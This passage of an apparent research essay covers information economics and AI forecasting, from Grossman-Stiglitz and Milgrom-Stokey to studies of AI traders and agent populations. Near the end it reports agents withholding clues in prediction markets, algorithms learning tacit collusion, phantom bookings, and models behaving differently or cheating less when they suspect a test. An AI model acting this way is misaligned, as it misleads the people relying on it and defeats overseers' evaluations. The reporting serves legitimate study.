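e^(−(m − P)²/2(σ² + h)).

Before paying for θ, a trader has to average the informed factor over all the values of θ that are consistent with the price. The average is the uninformed factor multiplied by √(σ²/(σ² + h)). The cost of the information multiplies utility by e^(ac), so

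informed utility / uninformed utility = e^(ac) × √(σ²/(σ² + h)).

Both utilities are negative, so informed traders are better off when this ratio is below 1. More traders then buy the information, which makes the price more revealing and raises the ratio. When the ratio is above 1, some informed traders stop paying. If both kinds of trader are to remain, the ratio must be exactly 1:

e^(ac) = √(Var(u given the price) / Var(u given the information)).

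Suppose that a = 0.01 and c = $9.53, so that e^(ac) = 1.1. The square of 1.1 is 1.21, so uninformed traders must face 21 per cent more variance than informed ones. If θ and ε each have a variance of 100, an informed trader faces a variance of 100, an uninformed trader faces 121, and someone who ignored the price would face 200. The price thus removes 79 per cent of the uncertainty about θ, and the remaining 21 per cent makes the research worth its cost.

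If the supply has a standard deviation of 1, about 19 per cent of traders buy the information. Doubling that standard deviation raises the share to 39 per cent but leaves the price exactly as informative as before. The extra variation in supply makes the information more profitable, so just enough additional traders buy it to offset the variation's effect on how informative the price is.

### Why the market needs noise

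If the supply never varies, no share of informed traders is stable. When any traders are informed, the price reveals θ exactly, and everyone faces a variance of 100. The utility ratio is then 1.1, so each informed trader would do better to stop paying. When nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and traders face a variance of 200 instead of 100. The ratio is then 1.1/√2 ≈ 0.78, so a trader would do better to buy the information.

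Without noise, the market can lack an equilibrium because the advantage of being informed drops to zero as soon as anybody is informed. A similar jump in the response of complacent voters left a pollster with no correct forecast. Even a little noise removes the jump. If the supply has a standard deviation of 0.01, about one trader in 500 buys the information, and the price again reveals 79 per cent of it. An equilibrium without noise exists if information is so expensive that e^(ac) is at least √2, because then nobody wants it.

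The proof assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable in a large market with many researchers, but a lone researcher would know that the price reveals θ only because of their own trades. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade approaches zero as the noise does, because people who learn almost everything from the price hold almost the same beliefs. A market that is costly to run will therefore close before the noise reaches zero.

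Opening more markets can also remove noise. A second security linked to the same payoff would give uninformed traders a second price, which could help them tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage of shares. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that competitive markets can reach an equilibrium only because transaction costs limit the number of markets. They want to redefine efficiency rather than abandon it, and they accept that prices reveal most of what informed traders know when information is very cheap or very precise.

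### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Traders can also learn from others' willingness to trade with them. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information alone gives rational traders no reason to trade. This no-trade theorem assumes that traders dislike risk, have already made every trade that benefits them all, and agree on how to interpret new information. It also assumes that their willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

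Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet. In a version about a harvest, Ben pays Ann a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is bad. The table gives the probability of each combination of weather and harvest.

| Weather | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can't tell weather 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the weather is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest two-thirds likely. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest two-thirds likely. Ann therefore wants to bet on a good harvest, and Ben wants to bet on a bad one.

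But Ben would refuse in weather 1, when a good harvest is 80 per cent likely. So if Ann knew only that the weather was 1 or 2, she could infer from Ben's acceptance that it was 2. She would then refuse, because she would have only a 25 per cent chance of winning. Similarly, Ann would refuse in weather 5, so Ben would refuse if he knew only that the weather was 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only in weather 3. The two harvests are then equally likely, so the bet is worth nothing, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it.

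The argument requires Ann and Ben to reason several steps about each other. If each asks only whether the other would accept based on the other's own evidence, they still bet. Milgrom and Stokey also prove that prices can change without any trade, and that traders can then ignore their private information because the price change contains all the information they need. They end by asking why anyone would gather information they can't profit from, and how it could be reflected in prices if nobody trades on it.

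In their view, only a model of how prices form could answer these questions. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their assumption of rational expectations makes such a model unnecessary, because under it every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is a good one because the assumption, like a shared reflective oracle, gives the traders consistent forecasts without explaining how they arrived at them.

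### Who pays for the research

Both puzzles are easier to resolve if some people trade for reasons unrelated to information about a share's value. Economists call them *noise traders*, and their unpredictable orders have the same effect as the random supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Someone who sells shares to buy a house may accept slightly less than the shares are worth, and a better-informed buyer earns the difference.

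The assumption is convenient for theorists because their models need traders who keep losing to informed ones. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes such traders as agents whose existence is theoretical. But traders commonly need cash or want to hedge a risk, and experiments support the prediction that prices reveal only part of what traders know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth studied 664 experimental markets with human traders and found that prices incorporated almost all public information but less than half of the private information. Peter Bossaerts and colleagues studied real prediction markets and found that a small minority of informed traders earned the profits that theory predicts for them, and that markets with such traders forecast better.

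Most investors pay professionals to do the research. In the model of Gârleanu and Pedersen (2018), in *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, investors pay to find a fund manager who has really done it, and the two share the gain. The model measures a market's inefficiency by the natural logarithm of the ratio of standard deviations in Grossman and Stiglitz's balance condition. In the example above, this is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. If managers charge 1 per cent of the money they invest, and investors' relative risk aversion is 3, the inefficiency is

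2 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.06.

The standard deviation of payoffs is therefore about 6 per cent higher for someone who knows only the price than for an informed investor. Gârleanu and Pedersen derived this figure from assumptions about fees and risk aversion, not from measured prices. An inefficiency of this size would be hard to notice. If the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above the safe rate by the volatility of its returns, were 0.4 for uninformed investors, it would be 0.53 for informed ones.

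Prices in this model can become almost efficient even if research stays expensive. If investors can find good managers more cheaply, they invest with fewer of them and share the cost of the research. But the paradox reappears among the managers. If investors could tell from a fund's size whether its manager did research, none would pay to check, and managers would have no reason to do any. The model therefore needs "noise allocators", who choose managers at random.

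### What happens to a trading signal after publication

Publishing a trading signal gives everyone a forecast they would otherwise have to pay for. If a study shows that a certain kind of share is likely to rise next month, traders who believe it buy those shares now. Their buying raises the price early, so the forecast loses its value.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff measured this effect for 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns. They compared returns during the period each study covered with returns after that period ended and returns after publication.

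| Period | Average return, if the original was 1% a month |
|---|---|
| Original data | 1.00% |
| After the data ended | 0.74% |
| After publication | 0.42% |

The first fall, of 26 per cent, can't be due to publication. Researchers who test many variables will find some that worked only by chance, and these stop working in new data. Swedroe's *When False Factors Are Exposed* cites research in which about half of the published signals earned nothing or lost money in data from outside the original studies. McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that such chance findings could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications.

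The estimates depend on the sample. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft covered 82 variables and found smaller declines, of about 10 and 35 per cent. However, the pattern of the declines supports their explanation. The returns that had looked most attractive fell most, while returns on shares that are risky or hard to trade fell less. The theory of costly information predicts this pattern, because traders stop exploiting a signal once the profit no longer covers their costs and risks.

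### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad news for the share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Buying shares with good news and selling those with bad news earned 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs. Only traders with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could have kept much of this. Later price movements were easiest to predict for small companies and after bad news.

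The strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 at the end of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more efficient as more traders used language models, but call the evidence only suggestive. The largest fall came between 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so traders who used language models can explain little of that fall, although they may have contributed to the later ones.

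### Better analysis and fewer new facts

Better forecasts might make prices less informative in one respect and more informative in another. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong with one whose AI model finds a subtle pattern in public reports. Both can profit, but only the first brings a new fact to the market.

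Analyzing public information can reduce how much private information reaches prices. If an AI model has already predicted strong sales from public reports, an investor's visit to the supplier changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on what the visit revealed. In one of Shimao's calculations, the precision with which prices reveal new private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopted a stronger model, then to 2.07 after all the investors retrained their models on the new prices.

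Once prices contain the results of an AI's analysis of the public record, they can be more useful to people who can't analyse that record as well. In Shimao's simulated markets with neural networks, wider adoption of the stronger model increased the value of seeing the price by 12.4 per cent for an observer with a simple forecasting model, but reduced it by 6.8 per cent for an observer with an advanced one.

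The benefit of upgrading from the weaker model to the stronger one also fell by 44 per cent as more investors upgraded. Shimao's formula for this benefit closely resembles the balance condition of 1980. Taking logarithms of that condition gives

c = (1/a) × ln(ratio of standard deviations),

and for normally distributed quantities this logarithm measures how much a trader's information adds to the price. Shimao's formula likewise divides the information that extra computing adds by the investor's risk aversion. If rivals' trades have already put the results into the price, the extra computing adds little.

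The evidence from outside the simulations is weaker. Across 58,807 quarterly results, current market data reduced a simple company earnings model's errors by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by 0.14 per cent. When Shimao gave two language models the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6 per cent less than the older GPT-5.2. These results fit the mechanism, but they don't show that real prices now contain fewer new facts.

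### Algorithms that learn to trade cautiously

Informed traders can also keep prices inefficient by trading less on what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several speculators know an asset's value. Each uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run profit from each action by trial and error. The speculators could not communicate, but they learned to make higher profits than competition would allow. Prices became less informative, and other traders found it harder to buy and sell without moving the price.

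This happened in two ways. In one, when there was little noise and prices were not very efficient to begin with, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to punish any that did not. If one speculator bought heavily on good news, the price rose sharply and the others responded by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues proved that perfectly rational speculators could sustain the same arrangement.

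With more noise or more efficient prices, rational speculators could not sustain it, but the algorithms still traded cautiously because of a bias in how they learned. An algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck often abandoned that kind of trade, so it never corrected its estimate. If it made money through good luck, it repeated the trade until the luck averaged out. Aggressive trades have more variable results, so the algorithms were more likely to abandon them. Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, the algorithms could stay wrong indefinitely about actions they no longer took.

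Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say the behaviour involves no agreement or intent. The objection is fair and may matter to a court, but prices are less informative whatever the behaviour is called.

A more serious objection is that the behaviour might not survive competition from better algorithms. All the speculators in the simulations used the same simple algorithm. Dou and colleagues argue that none would want to upgrade, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. But the first to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, and a newcomer would have no existing profits to lose.

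### AI agents in prediction markets

Prices can also miss information because traders fail to work out what other people's trades imply. Galanis tested language models on this in 1,772 small prediction markets. In each, three agents received private clues that together settled the answer to a yes-or-no question, and they traded a security that paid 1 for yes and 0 for no. An automated market maker accepted every trade and adjusted the price, so the market needed no noise traders. The market maker in effect pays for the information, because it loses money overall when traders move the price to the right answer.

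In theory, rational traders should bring the price in each of these markets to the correct value. The table shows the median market's probability for the right answer.

| Difficulty | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 |
| Medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

The hardest version resembles the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see everyone's face but their own and must infer whether theirs is dirty from what the others do. Like Ann and Ben's bet, it requires several steps of reasoning about what others know. Most people manage about two steps in such experiments, and Galanis found a similar limit for the agents. Telling the agents how earlier markets had gone did not help.

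In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they produced prices near 0.5 instead of confident mistakes. Those prices are less misleading to anyone who relies on them, but they give no more information about the answer.

The agents could also post public messages, but in 99 per cent of markets they left information out of them. They became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds. Galanis concludes that they were not really planning ahead, because an agent with a plan would reveal its clues only once there was nothing left to gain from hiding them, and rounds 3 and 6 were too early for that in a nine-round market.

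More capable agents earned higher profits, but an agent's profits fell as the average capability of its group rose. An agent that misreads others' trades is in some ways a noise trader, since agents that read those trades correctly profit partly from its mistakes.

### Cheaper forecasts

When forecasting gets cheaper, the balance that Grossman and Stiglitz described shifts. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) similarly predicts that cheaper AI models will force traders to meet higher standards of efficiency. The next table repeats the earlier example with only the cost of information changed.

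| Cost of information | Extra variance for uninformed traders | Traders who buy it |
|---|---|---|
| $9.53 | 21% | 19% |
| $5 | 10.5% | 29% |
| $1 | 2% | 70% |

If the information costs less than about 49 cents, every trader buys it. The market price then reveals about 99 per cent of it, and the missing 1 per cent gives nobody an advantage, because every trader already knows θ. The paradox therefore disappears for this information, even though it isn't free. This depends on noise, because if the supply never varied, a cost of one cent would bring the paradox back.

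More accurate information, unlike cheaper information, can reduce the share of traders who buy it. Suppose the cost stays at $9.53 and the total variance at 200, but researchers can learn a θ that accounts for 190 of that variance instead of 100. The price then reveals about 99 per cent of what informed traders know, yet the share of traders who buy the information falls from 19 to 7 per cent. Informed traders face so little risk that they take very large positions, so a few of them can move the price. If the information were perfect, no equilibrium would exist at any positive cost, even with noise.

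AI can reduce the cost of analysing public reports to almost nothing, but a visit to a supplier costs as much as before, so traders would still need a reward for making one. Shimao's results suggest that good public analysis can make them respond less to what they learn from the visit.

An advantage over other forecasters may not become cheaper either. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Jinfei Sheng and colleagues, in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more per year, adjusted for risk, than funds that did not. Part of that gain may depend on other funds not having adopted it. Once a model is cheap enough for all traders to use, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and a trader who wants to forecast better than rivals has to pay for something they lack.

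## Can AI agents forecast populations of their equals?

If many traders come to use the same few AI models, an AI agent forecasting the market will have to predict a population of agents about as capable as itself. Most measurements so far concern easier tasks, such as forecasting elections or predicting how a single model will behave.

### Forecasts of world events

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. The table gives the professionals' lead in points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

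| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |

The latest lead is too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

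*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) ranks several AI systems level with superforecasters on a benchmark of questions about future events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

Some of the AI systems' accuracy may come from other forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market and that none demonstrably beat it. On the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the organisers' baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. These models lack the tools that the best entrants use,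 so they may depend on the price more than those entrants do. But a whole population of forecasters can't rely on the price this way, because if every trader copied it, it would contain nobody's research, which is the problem Grossman and Stiglitz described.

In most of these questions, the forecast does not affect the event. An embedded predictor often needs a conditional forecast instead, such as how many drivers will take a road if the morning bulletin recommends it. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload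 a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Forecasting AI agents also requires knowing how capable they will be, and both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Predicting themselves and each other

An agent might try to predict its equals by asking itself what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can answer that question accurately. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. In one evaluation, a user disputes the model's correct answers in various subjects, and the model has to predict how often it will give in on each subject.

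The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they did not track them at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
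| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behavior poorly, and did at least as well when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's predictions rely on a theory of how AI assistants behave, with little information about how that model differs from them.

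Such a theory may be enough to forecast a population whose members behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation in a test of capability was specific to the model. In tests of whether agents follow a policy while carrying out tasks, the share was about 97 per cent, so other models' behaviour was a poor guide to how a given model would behave. Populations of agents are therefore likely to be harder to forecast this way than populations of chatbots answering exam questions.

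The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for a generic agent. In a group of such agents, each might therefore expect to behave better than the rest. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

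Models may predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers attributed this advantage to similarity, since every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other.

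Capable agents may also be easier to predict from their past decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used some of a model's responses to infer how probable the model considered something, and then predicted its remaining responses. These predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation for highly capable models and much less for weaker ones. The capable models were more consistent, so predicting them required less information about each new setting.

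Prediction is harder when the other agent is predicting too. Language models could usually predict fixed strategies from their code, but in a game where agents chose between two roads, they kept misjudging one another. Experiments like this mainly record agents' choices rather than their forecasts, so they measure mutual prediction only indirectly.

### From one agent to a team

Even an accurate forecast of each agent may not predict what a group will do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager and eight programmers all ran the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on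 average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance detection against cost.

Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, wrote programs that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, about 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone forecasting the news results from the sepsis results would have expected Mythos Preview to have the largest gap.

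Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it, and these three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. In the news task, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

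A forecaster who knows the cause can sometimes predict what will remove it. When the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, most teams came close to the single agents' results. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a team is organised as well as which model it runs. The surest way to learn how a team behaves is to test it. All five models came from one company, so teams of other models may behave differently.

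### When others adapt to the forecaster

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such surprises. Developers train and test AI systems on data that do not react to them, then release them among people, institutions and other AI systems that do.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables, and each has learned to make phantom bookings to secure more seats for its users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand seems high. The restaurants end up fully booked with empty tables, although every system has done what its designers asked.

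In the usual model of a learning agent, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Training treats P as fixed. After release, others observe the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, and adapt to it. The probability becomes

P_π(s′ | s, a),

which depends on the policy itself. Data from before the release can't contain reactions to that release, so the agent may face situations with no precedent. Success makes this worse, because the more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern, the more others gain by changing their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable agents to provoke sharper changes.

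This is a good argument against forecasters that only extrapolate from the past. It is weaker against a forecaster that models how others will react, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that the kind of adaptation may be predictable even when its details are uncertain. A forecaster can also learn the reactions by repeated retraining, as in performative prediction. That works best if people respond the same way each time they see a given forecast. A population of equally capable agents might change its response as soon as the forecaster had learned it.

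Even a good model of the reactions may leave several outcomes possible, as it did for the two drivers on a narrow road. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that details such as the timing and scale of an AI system's release may decide between such outcomes. If a forecaster neither publishes its forecasts nor acts on them, they don't affect the outcome, but the other agents still adapt to one another.

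A mathematical limit applies even if nobody adapts. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that any program meant to predict whether agents will run dangerous code must give a wrong answer, or none, about some agent. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and starts the dangerous code only if that program finishes, so predicting what the agent will do requires solving the halting problem. The proof gives no reason to expect errors about typical agents.

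### Running copies in a sandbox

AI agents are easier to forecast than people in one respect, because anyone with access to the model can run copies of it. A forecaster could watch how the copies behave in a sandbox, a closed environment with no effect on the outside world. The copies share the original agents' training, and Meulemans and colleagues add that agents with different origins may develop similar strategies if they face similar tasks. This method doesn't require agents to predict their own behavior, so the models' poor self-predictions are no obstacle.

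However, the sandbox has to resemble the real situation closely. Blandfort and Pawar also tested a version of this method by generating new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations and recording what the models did in them. The models' behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour in the original evaluations. The correlation reached 0.56 in a test of whether agents take harmful actions in pursuit of their goals, so the method may suit some behaviours much better than others.

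Large simulations also require a lot of computing. Simulating 1,000 agents takes about as much computing as the agents themselves use, and a forecaster needs repeated runs to find out how much the outcome varies. Twenty runs would take about as much as 20,000 agents use. If the agents don't affect one another, a random sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share that will choose an option, give or take about 5 percentage points. But agents on a road or in a market affect one another, and tests of single agents did not predict the behaviour of even nine-agent teams.

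A company with a large data centre might have enough computing power to run the full simulation. One agent among 1,000 equals would not, because it would need about 1,000 times its own computing power. If all 1,000 agents ran one, they would need the computing power of a million agents, plus whatever the simulated agents needed for their own simulations. The agents could split the work of a single simulation, but if they all saw the result, it would be a public forecast and would have to account for their reactions to it.

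Using statistics on past behaviour takes far less computation than running a model in new scenarios. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, the average behaviour of other models was also a much better predictor of the model's behaviour.

### When averages are steady

An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down this year but can predict roughly how many will. Similarly, the share of agents that choose an option might be predictable even if no single agent's choice is. This depends on how strongly the agents' choices are correlated.

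Suppose that each of N agents chooses A or B with probability one half. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, each choice has a variance of ¼. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of the share that chooses A is then

(1/N²) × [N × ¼ + N(N − 1) × ρ/4] = ¼ × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ does not. The table gives the standard deviation of the share, in percentage points.

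| Number of agents | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 22.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 22.4 |

With a modest correlation of 0.2, two agents make the same choice 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Yet this keeps the share of agents making a given choice uncertain by about 22 percentage points, however many agents there are.

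This uncertainty affects a forecaster who doesn't know what makes the agents choose alike. Suppose the morning news leads 72 per cent of agents to choose A on half of all days, and 28 per cent on the other half. The correlation between their choices is about 0.2. A forecaster who hasn't seen the news can only predict 50 per cent, and will be wrong by about 22 points every day. With 1,000 agents, a forecaster who knows how they respond to that morning's news will typically be wrong by only about 1.4 points. Running copies could reveal that response, so the similarity between copies helps a forecaster who can show them what the real agents will see. It doesn't help forecast next month's choices, because next month's news isn't available yet.

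Using models from different companies may not remove the correlation. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), models from four companies forecast all 104 matches, and none was more accurate overall than the betting market. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, though much of this agreement may reflect which team was better. Their bets differed more than their forecasts, with returns ranging from an 18 per cent loss to a 10 per cent gain, so agents with similar forecasts can still act differently.

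### Agents that suspect a test

An agent in a sandbox may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

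Other tests may make an agent look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study that its author calls very tentative, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of its attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

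These results suggest that this effect can change between two versions of one model, so a forecaster may not be able to use the same correction for every model and task. The errors might also grow in a simulated population, where each agent would react to others that were behaving unusually.

Checking such forecasts against what agents do in real use may also become harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

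### Predicting success without predicting moves

A chess player who faces a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Someone who gives a routine task to a capable coding agent can likewise expect a working program without knowing what the code will look like. These forecasts become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can overcome more obstacles to reach the same result.

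Knowing how capable agents are is less useful for forecasting when equals compete. If two equally strong chess programs play each other, their strength gives no reason to expect either to win. If 1,000 equally capable agents compete for 600 places, a forecaster can't tell which of them will succeed. The forecaster may be able to predict that all 600 places will be filled, but even that is uncertain when agents have to anticipate one another. In the San Francisco example, the tables stay empty even though each booking system succeeds in reserving them.

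The forecaster also has to know which goal an agent will put first. The sepsis teams could not meet both of their goals, so their programming skill did not determine whether they would catch most cases or keep costs down. Mythos Preview balanced the two goals very differently when it worked alone than when it worked with eight copies of itself.
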